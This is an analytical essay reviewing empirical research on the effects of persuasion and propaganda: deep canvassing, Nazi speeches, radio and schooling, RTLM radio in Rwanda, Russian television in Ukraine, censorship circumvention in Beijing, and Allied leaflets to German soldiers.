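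Phone calls don't clearly improve on this. If each call attempt takes a minute, a caller who reaches 19 percent of people and talks for 6.6 minutes has about five conversations an hour, twice as many as a door-to-door canvasser in the same four cities. But each phone conversation has half the effect, so an hour of calls achieves about as much as an hour of visits.

### Resistance or the cost of labour

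Labour costs largely explain why campaigns rarely use deep canvassing on a large scale. In a state with five million voters, visiting each voter once at the rates above would take about 525,000 paid hours and cost about $16 million. To finish in ten weeks, a campaign would need around 1,300 full-time canvassers, all trained to do more than read a script.

Even with free labour, the total effect would not be large. If canvassers reach 30 percent of voters and turn 4 percent of them into strong supporters, a full pass through the state raises strong support by 1.2 points. Return visits would reach more people, but these experiments tested only one conversation per person, so they don't show whether a second would add anything. Cheap labour could make the 1.2-point gain affordable. Nearly free canvassers could in principle return many times, as could the chatbots that researchers have since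 instructed to imitate deep canvassing.

It remains to explain why 96 people in a hundred did not become strong supporters, although some already were and others may have moved by less. In *Hear This*, a newspaper column in favour of "Radical Listening", Monbiot (2026) blames persuaders rather than voters for the poor results of ordinary campaigning. The immigration experiment partly supports him, since a better conversation worked on the same kind of voters who ignored the arguments. The listening experiment gives less support to listening as the remedy.

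Skill may also explain why the effect in Miami was twice as large as in the later door-to-door experiment on transgender people. The Miami canvass involved an organisation with long experience of the method. The groups in the later experiments had none, and Kalla and Broockman had predicted smaller effects for that reason. However, the Miami estimate came from only 501 people, and large early effects often shrink when experiments are repeated. Even if skill accounts for the whole gap, the best canvassers on record moved the average person by only about a sixth of a standard deviation.

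All these estimates come from people willing to answer surveys. Of the 217,600 voters invited to the immigration study, under 4 percent took the first survey. Weighting the sample to look more like the full list of voters usually made the effects slightly larger, but it can't correct for traits that the voter file doesn't record.

### Issues and candidates

The method has had smaller effects in elections between candidates. In 2020 People's Action, a network of progressive groups, used deep canvassing by phone to win votes for Joe Biden. Broockman and Kalla evaluated the results. Callers held nearly 700 conversations, mostly with rural white voters in six battleground states. People's Action reports that every 100 conversations added 3.1 votes to Biden's margin. If those votes came from people switching from Trump, about one and a half people switched per 100 conversations. At the phone rates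 above, each vote added to the margin would cost about $190, close to the $200 estimated for television advertising.

People's Action also claimed that the calls were 102 times more effective per person than the average presidential persuasion programme. The ratio is so large because that average is close to zero, and Kalla and Broockman's own best estimate for the effect of campaign contact in general elections is zero. The 3.1-point estimate is also imprecise. With 700 people in each group, a simple comparison has a standard error of about five points on the margin. Adjusting for people's earlier voting intentions greatly reduces that error, but the true effect could still be well below 3.1 points.

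Broockman and Kalla still thought the result notable. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Groundbreaking Study Shows 'Deep Listening' Over 100 Times More Effective* (2020), they said that Trump's approval rating had been steady and that respectful conversations had moved voters where many other tactics had failed. A longer, more personal script had not helped Working America in Ohio in 2016.

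Familiarity could explain much of the difference between issues and candidates. In Miami, support for the law in the placebo group fell once the survey defined "transgender", so some people had been answering without knowing whom the law protected. Few voters in 2020 were that unfamiliar with Trump. But a door-to-door canvass on abortion that used personal stories also failed to persuade, so the method does not work on every issue.

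## Nazi speeches, radio and schooling in Germany

People who think propaganda is powerful usually point to Nazi Germany. Selb and Munzert (2018) note in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* that it also prompted the research that found minimal effects. Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe, started the Erie County study after seeing how much influence Hitler seemed to gain through propaganda. Germany is a better place to look for large effects than an American election, in which two well-funded parties answer each other, because Hitler campaigned far harder than any rival and his government controlled radio, press, cinema and schools from 1933. Studies that measured some of these channels separately found that Hitler's speeches barely changed the vote, that radio helped whoever controlled it, and that children who went to school under the Nazis were still unusually antisemitic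 sixty years later.

### Speeches, 1927–1933

In February 1925 Hitler, who had just left prison, gave an inflammatory speech in Munich, and Bavaria banned him from speaking in public. Prussia, Saxony and many other states followed. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Between then and the election of March 1933 he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to over 37 percent in July 1932, and many historians have taken that rise as proof that the speeches worked.

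Hitler chose his stops carefully, so a simple comparison of visited and unvisited places would mislead. He preferred populous areas, where the Nazis tended to do worse, and once he began to travel by plane in 1932 he favoured places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert used such facts, along with his earlier visits and the speeches of Joseph Goebbels, to estimate each county's chance of a visit. They then paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had nearly the same chance, and compared how the vote changed in each:

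$$\text{effect} = (V_1 - V_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Here $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the Nazi share of eligible voters in the visited county before and after the visit, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the same shares in its partner county. If the share rose from 15 to 31 percent in the visited county and from 15 to 30.5 percent in its partner, the effect is half a percentage point. A county counted as visited if its centre lay within ten kilometres of a speech. Selb and Munzert excluded counties ten to twenty kilometres from a speech as partners, because people there might have travelled to hear Hitler.

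Most estimates were within a point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Before the July 1932 election, when the Nazis made their biggest gains, the estimate was slightly negative. The Nazis did no better in counties that Hitler visited three times than in those he visited once, and no better after rallies of more than 20,000 people than after small ones. The largest effect in any of the elections was on turnout, which fell by 2.4 points in visited areas relative to the others between 1928 and 1930. The drop hurt the Communists but left the Nazi vote unchanged. Selb and Munzert suggest that Nazi violence around the rallies kept opponents at home.

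The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Paul von Hindenburg, the 84-year-old incumbent, had won 49.5 percent in the first round to Hitler's 30.1. He did not campaign himself, and he limited campaigning by decree to the last six days. Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances in those six days, up to five a day. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* reports a gain of one to two points in the areas where he spoke. Those areas covered 32 counties and roughly four million voters, as estimated from Selb and Munzert's figures, so the speeches won perhaps 40,000 to 80,000 votes. Hitler's total rose by more than two million votes between the rounds, but he lost the election.

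The runoff differed from the other elections in two ways, either of which could explain the result. Hitler's side did nearly all the campaigning, and people voted within days of hearing him speak. Selb and Munzert tried to test whether the effect of speeches faded by counting only those given in the last two, four, eight or twelve weeks before each election, but the results were inconclusive.

A local comparison can miss a lot of persuasion. The average crowd was about 15,000. Suppose half of them were already Nazi voters or came from elsewhere, and the speech won over one in ten of the rest. That is a higher rate than the laboratory advertisement achieved, but it yields only 750 votes. In a county of 100,000 voters, that is three-quarters of a point, which is too small for the study to distinguish from zero. The study also can't detect any effect that newspapers spread evenly across the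 country, although Selb and Munzert think this was small because the Nazis' own national paper sold poorly and much of the other media was hostile. And it measures only what a Hitler visit added to everything else the party did. Two older studies found that the Nazi vote rose more where the party held more local meetings, though the party may have held them where it was already growing.

Still, the speeches could not have produced the Nazi surge directly. The party gained about 13 million votes between 1928 and July 1932. Even if all 455 appearances had drawn 15,000 people each, total attendance would have been under 7 million, including repeat visits. Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and voters' detachment from the established parties.

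### Radio before and after January 1933

Radio gives a clearer test because control of it changed hands within weeks. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, kept the Nazis off the air and introduced political news that favoured itself. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast for him.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse radio reception, which they estimated by predicting how signals weaken on their way from the transmitter. While the Weimar government controlled the news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better. In the campaign for the last competitive election, on 5 March 1933, radio helped the Nazis instead.

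The reversal is hard to explain by fixed differences between places. Towns near a transmitter could have been richer, or less drawn to the Nazis for reasons unrelated to broadcasting, but such differences would have pushed the vote in the same direction both times. Control of the programmes, however, changed during those five weeks. The government was also arresting its opponents by then, but it did so in places with poor reception too, so repression alone can't explain why areas with radio moved differently. Fear may still have made listeners more willing to go along with what they heard.

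After the election, radio continued to help the Nazis by bringing in new party members. Once the dictatorship was established, it led to more antisemitic acts and more denunciations of Jews to the authorities. Researchers have also linked it to how German soldiers later fought. But joining a party or informing on a neighbour doesn't prove that someone's mind has changed. Under a dictatorship, people can learn from broadcasts what the authorities will reward, and someone who has disliked Jews for years may act on that dislike for the first time.

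Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and had the opposite effect in places with little history of it. A national average would hide this difference. For example, if a broadcast raised support for antisemitic measures by six points in a third of the country and lowered it by two points in the rest, the average gain would be less than one point.

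Backfire was rare in the American experiments that looked for it, so the German result calls for some caution. Places with little history of antisemitism also differed from the others in religion, wealth and politics, and any of these differences might have made people distrust Nazi radio. Distrust could still explain the backfire, because listeners who thought the regime habitually lied would have had reason to move away from whatever it told them, and by 1933 many Germans had repeatedly voted against the Nazis.

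### Children who grew up under the regime

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines people who had been too young to vote for Hitler. Young Germans met antisemitic ideology in school, in the Hitler Youth, and through radio, print and film (Voth, 2015). The study used the German Social Survey, which in 1996 and 2006 asked a representative sample about their attitudes to Jews. Among all respondents, 17 percent said that Jews were to blame for their fate, 25 percent felt uncomfortable about a relative marrying a Jew, and 21 percent wanted to deny Jews equal rights (Sokol, 2015).

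People who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born before or after them. Age alone does not explain this, because people born before the 1920s would then have been the most antisemitic. The average view of Jews was also much more negative among people born in the 1920s and 1930s, so the difference was not confined to a few fanatics.

These attitudes had survived half a century of democracy, a free press and public condemnation of the Nazis' crimes. The longest measured effects of deep canvassing lasted a few months. In *Taught to hate*, the economists Voigtländer and Voth say nobody disputes that schooling and the media had some effect while the regime was in power, and that the open question was whether that effect would last in a democratic society.

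Indoctrination was most effective in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. In *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) had already found that votes for such parties between 1890 and 1933 predict anti-Jewish attitudes in the same places today, partly because parents pass their views to their children. A summary on History News Network also describes an "echo effect", in which younger residents of those districts were more antisemitic too, even after allowing for the earlier voting. Voth told Sokol that indoctrination has to be "compatible to something people already believe."

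Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably the most effective channel, because differences between places in radio, cinema and party membership did not explain the attitudes of that generation. This process of elimination is weaker evidence than a direct test, and every child went to school, so there is no unschooled group of the same age for comparison. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and the deaths of fathers and brothers, and some may have blamed Jews for these things. The link between their attitudes and old voting patterns makes it less likely that these experiences are the full explanation, because bombs fell on districts with and without an antisemitic past. But that link doesn't separate the influence of teachers from that of Hitler Youth leaders, or either from that of parents who agreed with them.

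Extended to repeated messages, Broockman and Kalla's formula for candidate ratings suggests why children would be easier to move than adults. After $k$ messages that a person treats as independent, they have moved this fraction of the way towards what the messages claim, where $u$ is again the person's uncertainty and $n$ the unreliability of each message:

$$\frac{ku}{ku + n}$$

As an invented example, suppose $u$ is a nineteenth of $n$ for an adult with settled views. One message moves them 5 percent of the way, and twenty move them 51 percent. A child for whom $u$ equals $n$ moves 50 percent after one message and 95 percent after twenty. But an adult who knows that the same ministry is behind all twenty messages should count them as little more than one, and so move closer to 5 percent. A ten-year-old is less likely to discount them this way, especially if the teacher, the youth leader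 and the family all agree. Years of repetition could therefore leave many adults largely unmoved and still shape their children.

### Where propaganda met existing opinion

Historians reached similar conclusions about adults from different evidence. In a 1983 essay, *How effective was Nazi propaganda?*, the British historian Ian Kershaw complained that most studies assumed it had succeeded. He argued that it worked when it built on people's existing values and prejudices, and did badly when it went against their loyalties or daily experience.

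*Nazi Propaganda and the Volksgemeinschaft* (Welch, 2004) examines the regime's most ambitious theme, a "people's community" in which ethnic unity would replace class division. Welch writes that recent research suggests a growing gap between this image and how Germans lived. He counts propaganda as a success if it kept the regime's opponents quiet, even without converting them. The regime's economic and welfare programme, together with propaganda in a closed environment, secured at least passive support, he argues, while terror restrained the rest. He quotes Aldous Huxley, who compared the propagandist to a man channelling an existing stream: "In a land where there is no water, he digs in vain."

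Nobody can measure precisely how far Nazi propaganda changed minds, because the Third Reich had no opinion surveys. Historians rely on secret reports from the SD, the security service of the SS, and from the Social Democrats' contacts in Germany, who reported monthly to the party's leaders in exile. By 1939 the SD had about 3,000 full-time officials and some 50,000 part-time agents, who passed on conversations they had held or overheard. Germans who feared informers presumably hid their views, and the exiles had reason to look for discontent, so Welch warns that historians must use both sources critically. The SD reports do at least show that the regime doubted its own powers of persuasion. Goebbels read them regularly, and Hitler was determined not to let food prices rise because he feared for his popularity.

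Nazi propaganda films met much less resistance when they attacked Jews than when they promoted euthanasia. In 1940 the regime, which had already begun to murder mentally ill people in secret, commissioned *Ich klage an*, a drama that presented euthanasia as mercy. Kallis (2005), in *Nazi Propaganda and the Second World War*, reports that audiences had mixed reactions, that Catholics criticised it, and that the regime concluded it was still far from changing people's minds. Antisemitic films such as *Jud Süß* used images long familiar to the public. The films differed in more than their subject, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it matches the radio evidence. The failure of the euthanasia film did little to protect the victims, because officials continued killing patients in secret.

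### Gullibility, childhood and terror

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses the German case to argue that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. In his view, Hitler won support by saying what many Germans already wanted to hear, and propaganda that contradicted their views mostly failed. The speeches study, the weak response to the euthanasia film, and the broadcasts that backfired in places with little history of antisemitism all fit this view well.

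The schooling evidence is harder for Mercier to explain. Prejudice was strongest in the districts where it had always been strong, but people born there in the 1920s and 1930s were more antisemitic than their older neighbours, who had grown up without Nazi teachers. The regime therefore added to existing prejudice. Mercier could reply that children who believe their teachers and parents aren't being gullible, because trusting them is usually sensible. That may be fair, but a government that controls the teachers can still exploit that trust.

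People who feared arrest said what the regime wanted and kept their doubts to themselves, so their obedience is poor evidence that propaganda persuaded them. But obedience was often all the regime needed. It could persecute Jews with the enthusiasm of a minority and the silence of almost everyone else, without converting most Germans.

### What a monopoly removes

After 1933 competition hardly limited Nazi propaganda within Germany, because no rival party could reply to a broadcast. The change in radio's effect within five weeks suggests how much control of the content mattered. Reach also became much less of a limit. Radio missed people without a set or a signal, and adults could ignore it, but children had to attend school.

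Adults' existing beliefs still limited what Nazi propaganda could do. Even with every station and newspaper under its control, the regime found it far easier to intensify old prejudices than to replace old values. Children had fewer settled beliefs to overcome. Anyone who controls what people hear for their first fifteen years can partly decide what their prior beliefs will be, so this limit is less fixed than it appears from studies of adult voters.

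People also learn things from outside the media a regime controls. Kallis dates the regime's loss of its "monopoly of truth" to 1943 and 1944, after the defeat at Stalingrad. Families could compare claims of victory with casualty notices, bombed streets and banned foreign broadcasts. Germans had much less chance to check what teachers told them about Jews, because the regime had driven out or murdered most of the Jewish neighbours who might have proved the teachers wrong. That may be one reason antisemitism outlasted the belief in victory by so many years.

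## Broadcasting and censorship in Rwanda, Ukraine and China

The Nazi regime controlled what Germans heard and could also arrest them for disagreeing, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from its messages. In three later cases, who received the message depended on chance or an experiment, which makes its effect easier to isolate. In Rwanda in 1994, hills kept some villages from hearing a radio station that called on people to kill their neighbours. In Ukraine in 2014, only some areas received Russian television. In Beijing between 2015 and 2017, two economists gave randomly chosen students a way round internet censorship.

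### A radio station and a genocide

In April 1994, after attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organised the murder of the Tutsi minority. By late July they had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, along with many moderate Hutus. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches, demanded their extermination and let listeners know that the government would not punish the killers. Few newspapers reached the countryside, so radio was most people's only source of news.

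Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's terrain to estimate how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. The station had two transmitters, and a hill could block the signal to one village but not to the next. He used engineering software to predict what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local district, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by other civilians.

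Full RTLM radio coverage raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62 to 69 percent compared with no coverage. The average village had about 4,850 inhabitants and, by the study's figures, roughly 340 people prosecuted, so full coverage would add about 200 participants, or four in every hundred inhabitants. Most people who could hear RTLM did not join the killing, but a minority can carry out a massacre.

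Few villages had full coverage, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station accounted for 9.9 percent of all participants, or about 51,000 people. For militia violence, the share was 29 percent, or about 22,000 people. About 6,000 of these joined because their own village had reception, and the other 16,000 joined because villages within ten kilometres did. Interviews with killers suggest that this happened because militiamen drove in from neighbouring areas, led the attacks and pressured local men to take part. He found no such spillover among ordinary civilians.

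Two checks support the estimate. Radio Rwanda, the state station, was much less extreme, and its reception had no detectable effect on the violence, so access to a radio signal was not enough to increase it. The second check uses a survey from 1999 and 2000 instead of prosecutions, which are an imperfect record of who took part. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception reported more deaths among their children, mainly their sons.

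The broadcasts had about half as much effect where the share of household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. Schooling seems to have protected people from propaganda in Rwanda, unlike in Nazi Germany, even though Rwanda's schools had taught history through ethnic stereotypes.

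RTLM told its listeners that they could take their neighbours' property and that Hutus who refused to join the killing would count as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was real, since militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed them. Listeners could therefore take part out of greed or fear without becoming more hostile to Tutsis.

### How much the radio explains

Some popular accounts give RTLM a much larger role, and its nickname was "radio machete". The political scientist Scott Straus challenged this view in a 2007 article, which he later condensed. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, points out that the genocide was national but the station's range was not. The violence also began at different times in different regions, and none of four guesses at the station's range matched the pattern. Most of the killing took place by early May, while the most inflammatory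 surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. (Only 34 transcripts survive from the trial of the station's leaders, just four of them definitely from the worst weeks, so they say little about what listeners heard in April.)

Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 2002. About 85 percent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after an official, a prominent local figure or a group of violent men asked them in person. The 15 percent who said radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more likely to have led others, but they may already have been the most violent men.

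These answers are more consistent with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate than they seem. If RTLM influenced a militia leader who then recruited twenty men from the next village, all twenty could truthfully say that radio had not influenced them. The estimate of 10 percent is also close to what Straus calls a marginal but real effect. Both accounts contradict the idea that the station turned a whole population into killers.

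Another objection, in Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), is that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses, and passed on what they heard. One militiaman spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then climbed down to tell people the news. In the 1991 census 34 percent of households owned a radio, but on Yanagizawa-Drott's map only about 20 percent of the population had a usable signal.

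However, if people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, exposure differed less between villages than the map shows, and the method would normally understate the station's effect. It would overstate the effect only if errors in the map were correlated with some other cause of violence. Danning suggests that terrain could create such a correlation, since it affects the signal and may also affect whether families live on hillsides or in valleys.

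He also found that adding RTLM reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions. A cause of a tenth of the violence might add little to a prediction when other differences between places matter much more, but the result does show that the pattern is weak. The estimate for violence by ordinary civilians is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual.

Danning cites another study, by Nyseth Brehm, which compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM coverage and killing. This method may miss an effect, because the north had better reception but fewer Tutsis, and the rebel army that ended the genocide advanced from there. Yanagizawa-Drott compared neighbouring villages to avoid this problem.

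### Russian television in Ukraine

In 2014 Ukrainians elected a new president and parliament, months after protests had toppled a pro-Russian president and Russia had seized Crimea. Russian television covered these events with an obvious political agenda, and its analogue signal reached some parts of Ukraine but not others. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) treated differences in reception as accidental and combined detailed local election results with a survey of voters. That assumption is harder to justify than in Rwanda, because places near the border tend to have both a better signal and closer ties to Russia, so the study has to compare places that are otherwise similar.

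"Electoral Effects of Biased Media: Russian Television in Ukraine" found that Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates in Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. The gain seems to have come more from persuading people to vote differently than from bringing existing supporters to the polls.

The effect was largest among voters who already favoured Russia, while strongly pro-Western voters moved little or even in the opposite direction, according to a summary of Peisakhin and Rozenas on PoliSciData. Voters who favoured Russia could still be persuaded because their sympathy did not settle which party to vote for, especially after the fall of a president many of them had supported. Television could have given them a reason to stay with the pro-Russian side, much as the 1940 campaign activated undecided voters in Erie County.

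They may also have watched more Russian television than others did, so part of the difference between the groups could come from exposure. But lower exposure can't explain any movement in the opposite direction, since people who don't watch a channel should not react to it.

*When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?*, by Peisakhin and Rozenas, describes the result as polarisation, with the broadcasts pushing each side further towards its own extreme. This can happen even when the average effect is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that the signal raises the pro-Russian vote by six points among sympathisers and lowers it by one point among everyone else. In a town where 70 percent are sympathisers, the pro-Russian vote rises by 3.9 points. In a town where 10 percent are, it falls by 0.3 points, so the gap between the towns widens by 4.2 points.

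This differs from the parallel updating that Coppock found, and the source may be one reason. In most of the American experiments, readers had no strong reason to think the source was hostile to them. A pro-Western Ukrainian watching Russian television just after Russia had taken Ukrainian territory could reasonably treat its claims as a sign that the opposite was true. Ukrainians also watched over a long period and argued with neighbours about what they saw, whereas participants in an experiment usually read a message once, alone.

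### Uncensored internet in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign news sites, so readers need software to reach them. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave randomly chosen university students in Beijing free tools to bypass censorship for 18 months, and left a control group with the usual restricted internet. For four months they also encouraged some of the students with access to visit blocked Western news outlets. An early draft of the paper reports 1,800 students, while *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports 1,400.

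Free access led students to look for politically sensitive information only when combined with temporary encouragement, and they kept looking after the encouragement ended. Chen and Yang recorded which foreign sites the students with access visited and whether they later paid for access themselves, so the findings don't rely only on what students said about their reading.

Students who read this material changed their views, and the changes lasted. They knew more about current events, became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan to leave the country, according to the American Economic Association. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes measured. If the outcomes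 follow a bell curve, that is about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for deep canvassing in Miami. But the figure for the students includes their knowledge, which is easier to change than their attitudes, and it reflects months of access rather than one ten-minute conversation.

Students who became better informed passed on some of what they had learned, but the effect on others was small. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If each person who changes goes on to change $r$ other people on average, and $r$ is below 1, the total is

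$$\text{total changed} = \frac{\text{changed directly}}{1 - r}$$

If each informed student informed 0.1 others on average ($r$ = 0.1), informing 100 students would inform about 111 people in all. For RTLM's broadcasts to have led 22,000 people to join militias, 6,000 of them directly, $r$ would have to be about 0.73. Militiamen went out to recruit others and were safer in a large group, whereas a student who has read a banned article has little to gain from passing it on and perhaps something to lose.

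Chen and Yang conclude from their model that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to an uncensored internet, because few would use it to look for political news and those who did would inform few others. Yang advised people who want to weaken censorship that "we have to carefully think about the demand for information too."

The sample limits how far this result applies. Students at universities in Beijing are better educated than most Chinese citizens and may find it easier to use foreign news. Some may also have hidden critical opinions from the researchers who gave them the software, or exaggerated those opinions to please them.

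### Propaganda as a show of strength

The Chinese government uses censorship to keep information out, but it also broadcasts a great deal of propaganda that many citizens don't believe. Huang (2015) argues that such propaganda often serves to show the government's power rather than to persuade. Producing so much of it is expensive, so being able to do it is evidence of power, whatever the content. He cites *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state's television news programme, which has changed little despite many calls to modernise it.

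Suppose a citizen thinks the government is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong government would have a 90 percent chance of filling the airwaves with slogans, and a weak one a 30 percent chance. If slogans do fill the airwaves, the citizen should put the chance that the government is strong at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent, even if the citizen thinks every slogan is false.

Huang found that Chinese college students with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Students were not randomly assigned to more or less exposure, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, a later survey experiment by Huang, provides stronger evidence. Participants saw heavy-handed messages from a real government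 campaign, which could worsen their opinion of the regime but also made them less willing to protest. *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest* (Huang and Cruz, 2022) adds that propaganda can restrain protest through what people believe about others, since someone who doesn't believe a slogan may still stay at home if they expect everyone else to believe it.

More attractive propaganda is not clearly more persuasive. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) found that Chinese state media's use of entertaining content rose sharply over the past decade. In its two large randomised experiments, such content did not engage audiences more or strengthen their emotional attachment to the government, and it put off people who wanted serious news. *Political context and citizen information* (2019), a survey experiment, found that propaganda had no effect on average internet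 users but improved the opinions of well-informed people when events confirmed its claims.

### Different audiences, different obstacles

RTLM needed to persuade its listeners of very little. Much of its effect can be explained in the same way as that of the slogans Huang studied: people learn from both who has power and what others are likely to do. That knowledge discourages people in China from protesting, because they expect to be alone, but it encouraged Rwandan men who were already willing to kill, because they could expect company and no punishment. Yanagizawa-Drott found that militia violence rose sharply only once a large part of a village could receive the station. This pattern would appear if people acted only when they expected others to act, although his estimates at each level of coverage are imprecise.

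Russian broadcasters could do little to persuade the pro-Western voters who distrusted them. A stronger signal would have reached more of these voters, but might have reduced the pro-Russian vote. Their distrust was specific to the source, so a Ukrainian channel making the same argument might have met less resistance, but the study did not test one.

The students in Beijing could open the blocked sites and were willing to change their minds, but without encouragement they did not look. Once encouraged, they kept reading the sites after the encouragement ended, whereas the Fox News viewers mostly went back to Fox when the payments for watching CNN stopped. The Fox viewers already had a source of political news that they preferred and trusted, while the students may not have known what the blocked sites had to offer. If so, brief encouragement can be enough where people have never tried an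 alternative, but someone still has to provide it. A government can therefore keep its citizens from foreign news without blocking every route to it, as long as few people go looking.

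## Allied propaganda to German soldiers, 1943–1945

The Allies dropped millions of leaflets a week on German soldiers in France and Italy, who could hardly avoid them. Many specialists had expected such propaganda to destroy the soldiers' will to fight, partly because of the legend that leaflets had defeated Germany in 1918. The best-known study of its effects concluded that soldiers read the leaflets, often believed them, and mostly went on fighting.

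*Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (Shils and Janowitz, 1948) drew on captured German documents, interrogations of prisoners and a monthly opinion poll of them. Shils and Janowitz had both worked in the Psychological Warfare Division of the Allied headquarters, which produced many of the leaflets. That gave them reason to find that propaganda worked, so their doubts about its effect carry some weight. They admitted that the studies "left much to be desired from the standpoint of scientific rigor".

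### The men beside him

Shils and Janowitz's explanation centres on the primary group, the American sociologist Charles Cooley's term for people who know each other face to face and come to think of themselves as "we". For a soldier it meant the few men he ate, slept and fought beside. Such groups held together when the men lived close together and could talk freely, when sergeants and junior officers looked after them almost as fathers would, and when soldiering made them feel manly. The rest of the army helped by keeping them supplied. Shils and Janowitz argued that men in an intact group fought hard whatever their politics.

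They cite evidence that most soldiers cared little about anything further away. Three weeks after Aachen fell, many prisoners from the surrounding area had not heard about it. Of 140 men captured on 23 and 24 December 1944, during Germany's last major offensive in the west, 35 percent knew about the offensive and 7 percent thought it significant. In September 1944, only 5 percent of 634 prisoners said they worried about anything besides personal or family matters, although more than half thought Germany was losing or were unsure it would win. Of 53 actual or potential deserters in the Mediterranean, one gave a political reason.

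Shils and Janowitz allowed for two exceptions. A "hard core" of fervent Nazis fought for the cause, and fear of the Russians probably stiffened resistance even in the west, as men transferred from the eastern front told their new comrades what they had seen there.

Trust in Hitler was hard to explain on this account. Between the Normandy landings in June 1944 and January 1945, more than 60 percent of prisoners expressed confidence in him in all but two of the monthly samples. In the same period, well over half of the prisoners in seven polls out of eight thought the German army could not defeat the Allies in France. Prisoners reconciled these beliefs by assuming that Hitler had a reason they did not know about, since otherwise he would not go on wasting lives. A soldier who reasoned like this could accept every fact in a leaflet about lost battles without blaming Hitler for the defeats. Older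 men also remembered that he had given them work after the unemployment of the early 1930s, and even some left-wing soldiers gave him credit for it.

Confidence in Hitler among German prisoners fell to about 30 percent only in the spring of 1945, as Allied firepower and deep advances broke up the army. Shils and Janowitz concluded that soldiers' loyalty to him had depended on their small groups and collapsed when those groups did. The timing doesn't prove this, because total defeat also became undeniable in those weeks. But most prisoners had been pessimistic about the fighting in France since the previous summer without losing faith in Hitler, so expecting defeat was not enough to destroy their trust.

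### What soldiers remembered

Interrogators also asked prisoners which themes they remembered from Allied leaflets. The table gives the percentage who mentioned each theme, excluding prisoners who remembered nothing. Some men named more than one theme.

| Theme | 15–31 Dec 1944 (60 men) | 1–15 Jan 1945 (83 men) | 15–31 Jan 1945 (99 men) | 1–15 Feb 1945 (135 men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good treatment as a prisoner, survival through surrender | 63 | 65 | 59 | 76 |
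| Military news | 15 | 17 | 19 | 30 |
| Germany's hopeless strategic position | 13 | 12 | 25 | 26 |
| Hopeless position of the soldier's own sector | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Attacks on German leaders | 7 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The Allies had given a great deal of space to attacks on the Nazi leadership, but hardly anyone remembered them. Descriptions of how the Allies would govern Germany were remembered no better. The table probably exaggerates the success of the promise of good treatment. The men answering had just become prisoners and depended on that promise, so it would come to mind first. Remembering a message also does not mean that they acted on it.

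### Why attacks on Hitler failed

Martin Herz was chief leaflet writer at the Allied headquarters, and before that worked with the US Fifth Army in Italy. In *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (1949), he describes how critics at home wanted him to tell German soldiers how wicked Hitler was. He replied that convincing a man of the evil of Nazism might take months or years, but convincing him that he was beaten and should give up was much quicker. Many Germans who thought the war a mistake, or even a crime, still resented insults to Hitler from the enemy.

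The Soviet army had tried the political approach. One of its 1942 leaflets announced the alliance with Britain and the United States and told German soldiers to save Germany by overthrowing Hitler, which a private could not do. Herz thought that people told to do something impossible either despair or turn against whoever is asking, and he believed that such leaflets had stiffened German morale outside Moscow. He based this partly on conversations with Austrian Communists who had worked on the campaign, and nobody measured the effect.

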